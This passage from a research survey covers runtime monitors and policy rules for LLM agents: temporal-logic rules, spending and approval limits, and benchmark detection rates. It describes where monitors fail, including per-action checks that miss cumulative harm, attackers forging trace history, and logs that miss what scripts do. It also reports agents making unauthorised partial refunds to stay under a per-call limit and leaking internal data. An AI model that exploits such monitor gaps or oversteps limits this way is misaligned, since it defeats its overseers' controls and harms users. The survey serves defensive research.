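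The approvals are missing because of how the tasks work. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start, and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a later step. STAC's users write more messages, but only three chains contain permission before the harmful step. The researchers compared this with τ-bench, the customer service tasks on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Agents there must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs contain permission before a change. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

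Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The first word list counted a tool as an approval if its name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge". "Slack" contains those letters, so 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. Correcting this and similar mistakes raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Such a mistake would be worse under Rule 3, since every false approval would permit another high-risk action. Other plausible ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9%, with false alarms on 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

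Guards based on language models also have trouble telling risky actions from harmful ones. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a model trained to judge each proposed call, and 43.6% of its false alarms involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. A language model cannot reliably replace a monitor that follows the whole trace, either. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as judges had difficulty with patterns that extend over time, and recommends formal monitors for those patterns.

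### Checking whether a payee is known

Two further rules in the study by Kekatos and colleagues do use the history of the run. For banking, the monitor raises an alarm only if the agent pays someone who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data so far:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

The rule for office tasks does the same for email recipients who have not appeared in the user's directory or calendar. Writing these rules in LTL would require a list of all possible payees and recipients.

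| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office: any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

Each of the two data rules flags only some of the runs that the simpler rule flags, so it can't catch an attack that the simpler rule misses, and its only advantage is fewer false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banking runs are successful attacks. At the rates in the table, the simpler rule would catch about eight of them and raise 436 false alarms. The data rule would catch seven and raise 238, which is still 34 for each attack it catches.

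These rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement is well supported. Among 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the data rule removed 75 false alarms, and the false alarm rate fell for 20 of 22 models and stayed the same for the other two. A harmless run may still set off one of the other rules, however. With all five rules active in all four environments, adding both refinements reduced the share of flagged harmless runs from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%.

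A rule that relies on history can fail if an attacker influences the contents of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues showed that such an attacker can make an unknown payee look familiar. They then tightened the conditions under which the monitor trusts an entry, which stopped the attacks they tried without changing detection or false alarms.

### A count tested on six events

The only counting rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested is the one already mentioned, an alarm at a third adjustment of a device within six hours. With d for the device and s for the number of the adjustment, the monitor looks for

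(c ← CNT s; d O[0,6h] actuate(d, s)) ∧ c ≥ 3

Their log has adjustments at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, and MonPoly raised an alarm only at hour 5. The window contained two adjustments at hour 33 and only one at hour 40. They also generated 200 traces for this rule, including some at the edge of the window, and MonPoly gave the correct verdict on all of them. Because the researchers wrote the traces to fit the rule, the perfect score shows that MonPoly counts correctly, but not how often agents adjust devices too frequently or how often this does harm.

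To make tests on real runs possible, the researchers propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

- the time, the actor, the tool and the type of action
- the object, the recipient and the source
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state of the system before and after the event
- the trust domain, which shows how far the monitor may trust the information

The test software already has all this information when an agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little effort. But the approval field would stay empty in tests like AgentDojo, where nobody has a chance to approve anything.

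Rule 5 needs two more fields, an amount and a separate identifier for each payment. The monitor could calculate the amount from the account balance before and after the payment, but only if nothing else changes the balance in between.

### What checks on single actions cannot determine

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that the usual kind of control can't detect harm that builds up over a run. A company admits an agent with certain behaviour in mind, which corresponds to a set of acceptable traces. The control system produces a signal that is 1 if it finds a violation and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes that this signal depends only on whether individual actions break a fixed rule, and calls this local observability. The paper's main theorem is that, under this assumption, the signal isn't enough to determine whether a trace is acceptable.

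Rule 1 shows why. Suppose every grant is permitted individually. A trace of three grants and a trace of four then both have a signal of 0, but only the trace of three obeys Rule 1. Any calculation based on the signal alone gives the same result for both traces, so it must be wrong about one of them. A more sophisticated check doesn't help if it still considers each grant separately.

The theorem assumes that acceptable traces differ from the others in some property of the whole trace. If the company forbids only deleting a log, checking each action on its own is enough.

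The weak point is the claim that every practical control system satisfies the assumption. Many do, and *PASTABench* (2026) observes that existing guards typically judge decisions independently and so have difficulty detecting cumulative risks. But a counter breaks the assumption, because it gives different results for a third and a fourth grant even when the text of the rule stays the same.

Some systems already keep a count. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a rule that denies any transfer above 10 with one that checks a team's accumulated spending against its limit. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway to language models with rules on spending per day or month. Under one example rule, a user gets an email at 90% of the monthly allowance and is blocked from further use at 100%. The theorem is a good argument for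 keeping a count, but it is not an objection to systems that already do.

Fernandez proposes a different remedy, which is to record how often an agent uses each tool at the start and measure how far it later drifts from that pattern. In one simulation, the agent gradually replaced low-risk tools with medium-risk ones. Checks against the ordinary rules found no violation in 300 steps, while the drift measure crossed its alarm threshold 206 steps after the change began. But those checks could not have caught the use of a forbidden tool, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six available to the agent.

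A counting rule could also have detected this change. Medium-risk tools made up 20% of the first 50 steps and 70% of the last 50, so a limit of 20 such steps in any 50 distinguishes the two. Even LTL can state that limit, because the limit and the window length are both fixed. With the drift measure, nobody has to predict which tools the agent will use more often. The measure is less suitable for small totals, because a fourth grant in a run of 1,000 events hardly changes the pattern. Fernandez leaves tests on agents with live language models to future work.

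### Facts that the trace does not contain

Sometimes the monitor has the right rule and all the agent's actions, but lacks a fact about the world. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an overview written for a partner company, then a quarterly report, and then to email a combined summary to the partner. The report is internal, so the email breaks company policy. Neither the file name nor the text shows that the report is internal. The rule itself is simple enough for LTL:

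G (external_email → ¬O read_internal)

However, the monitor can evaluate it only if something tells it which documents are internal.

Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar but safe ones, and tested five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. In the seven cases where the violation built up over a session, like the one with the quarterly report, the models broke it in 34 of 35 runs. Wu and Gong had told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which they acknowledge probably raised these figures. Adding the general rules to the prompt, but not the facts about each file and person, reduced violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky runs.

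They then built a checker, Sentinel, with access to the company's records about documents and people. It would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations in the recorded runs and only five harmless runs. They removed entries from the records at random to test how much this result depended on them. Using a set of violations that Sentinel caught completely with full records, they found that it caught 86.8% on average with 90% of the entries and 51.6% with half of them. It caught 40% when they removed all labels that show whether something is internal or external.

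The same limit applies to totals, for instance when no record shows that two payees have the same owner. A company with incomplete records may therefore gain more from improving them than from adopting a richer rule language.

### What a correct count needs

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls the problem behind Rule 5 a "cumulative sum violation". In its example, an agent may spend up to 100 dollars on one purchase and 250 dollars a day, and makes three purchases of 90 dollars. A running total detects this, but any count is right only under these conditions:

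| Condition | How the count otherwise goes wrong |
|---|---|
| It continues across sessions | The agent starts each task with a new limit |
| It includes every agent working under the limit | A second agent obtains the fourth permission |
| It identifies people and systems correctly | One owner receives payments under two names |
| It includes every effect | One tool call runs a script that makes 50 payments |
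| It distinguishes attempts from completed actions | Refused requests use up the limit |
| It recognises the type of each event | A call to a Slack tool counts as an approval |
| It uses the right clock | A payment from yesterday counts as today's |
| Its unit reflects the harm | One email does more damage than a hundred others |

Several systems address the second condition. *Agent libOS* (2026), an operating layer for agents, counts an agent's usage against that agent and every agent above it in the chain of delegation. *Concordat* (2026) divides an agent's budget when the agent delegates work, much as Agent Contracts does.

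Ferrando tested how monitors perform when information is missing. In his experiment, an agent may send an external report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident. Of eight requests to send a report, six were unsafe, some because they lacked approval and others because of their content or destination. With complete information, two monitors together blocked all six and allowed both valid requests. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, one unsafe request got through because an approval for one incident counted for another. When the monitor received the requests but not the approvals, it blocked both valid requests.

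Whether a failed attempt should count depends on what the limit is for. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test of how models use a limited computing budget, counts a command as soon as the system accepts it, even if it later fails, which makes sense because a failed command also uses computing time. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, counts only payments that have gone through. *AESP* (2026), another payment system, also includes amounts reserved for payments in progress. If nobody knows whether an operation succeeded, Agent libOS counts the maximum the operation could have used unless a better measurement is available.

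A log of tool calls can miss effects because it records what the agent requested, not everything the tool then did. The operating system keeps a more detailed record, including the files and network connections that a program opened. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares the two kinds of record for the same sessions and reports that no earlier study had done so. The operating system's record might show that a script contacted a bank 50 times, but not necessarily how much it paid.

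More logging can't satisfy the last condition if the harm is in the meaning of a text. This is the main reason the five approval rules caught so few of the unsafe records in R-Judge, many of which involve false information, bad advice or breaches of privacy. In STAC, about 29% of the chains are of types where the harm lies in the content. Tiffany and colleagues concede that even their policy language can't express exactly whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Capping the number of emails limits how many bad summaries an agent can send, but one may be enough to cause the harm.

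### Tests with running agents

Large tests with live models now cover rules about order and data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated the policies of a simulated airline and shop into Datalog, a logical language for database queries, and enforced them on agents. It ran 1,968 trials for each of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It reports that when enforcement blocked a violation, agents complied better and still completed their tasks about as often. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's plan before it starts and its actions during the run. Its agents never violated the formal rules, and their task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than under the best alternative. As with Agent-C, the perfect score measures compliance only with the rules as the researchers wrote them.

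Tests of limits on totals mostly concern cost. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded a budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limits each task to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls to stop attackers from wasting an agent's resources. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) has a strict setting that stops an agent after 10 tool calls or 5 cents of spending. The agent can still overspend in the turn that crosses the cost limit, as with the token budgets in Agent Contracts. LTL could state all of these fixed limits.

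Limits on payments are closer to preventing harm. In the *APEX* experiments, a daily spending limit reduced total spending by 27.3%, or 150 dollars. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the system blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. This shows that the limit worked as intended, but not that the blocked payments would have done harm.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested payment rules on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one setting, the agents were allowed to pay anyone, so only rules on amounts and limits could stop a transfer. These rules blocked 16 of 1,928 transfers. The transfers were spread over 1,909 separate tests, so almost every test contained only one, and a limit on the total had little to add up.

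In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked a support agent for a 1,200-dollar refund, although the agent could refund at most 500 dollars per call. The agent should have passed the request on without paying anything. In nine of 60 runs, it instead made a smaller refund that the customer had not agreed to. Three such refunds could have added up to the full 1,200 dollars without breaking the per-call limit. A limit on total refunds per customer would prevent them from adding up to that amount, but would not prevent the first wrong refund.

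*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tests a daily limit on transfers against a model instructed to exceed it. Such a test can show whether a limit holds when an agent tries to exceed it, but not how often an agent with an ordinary task would reach a harmful total through steps that are each permitted.
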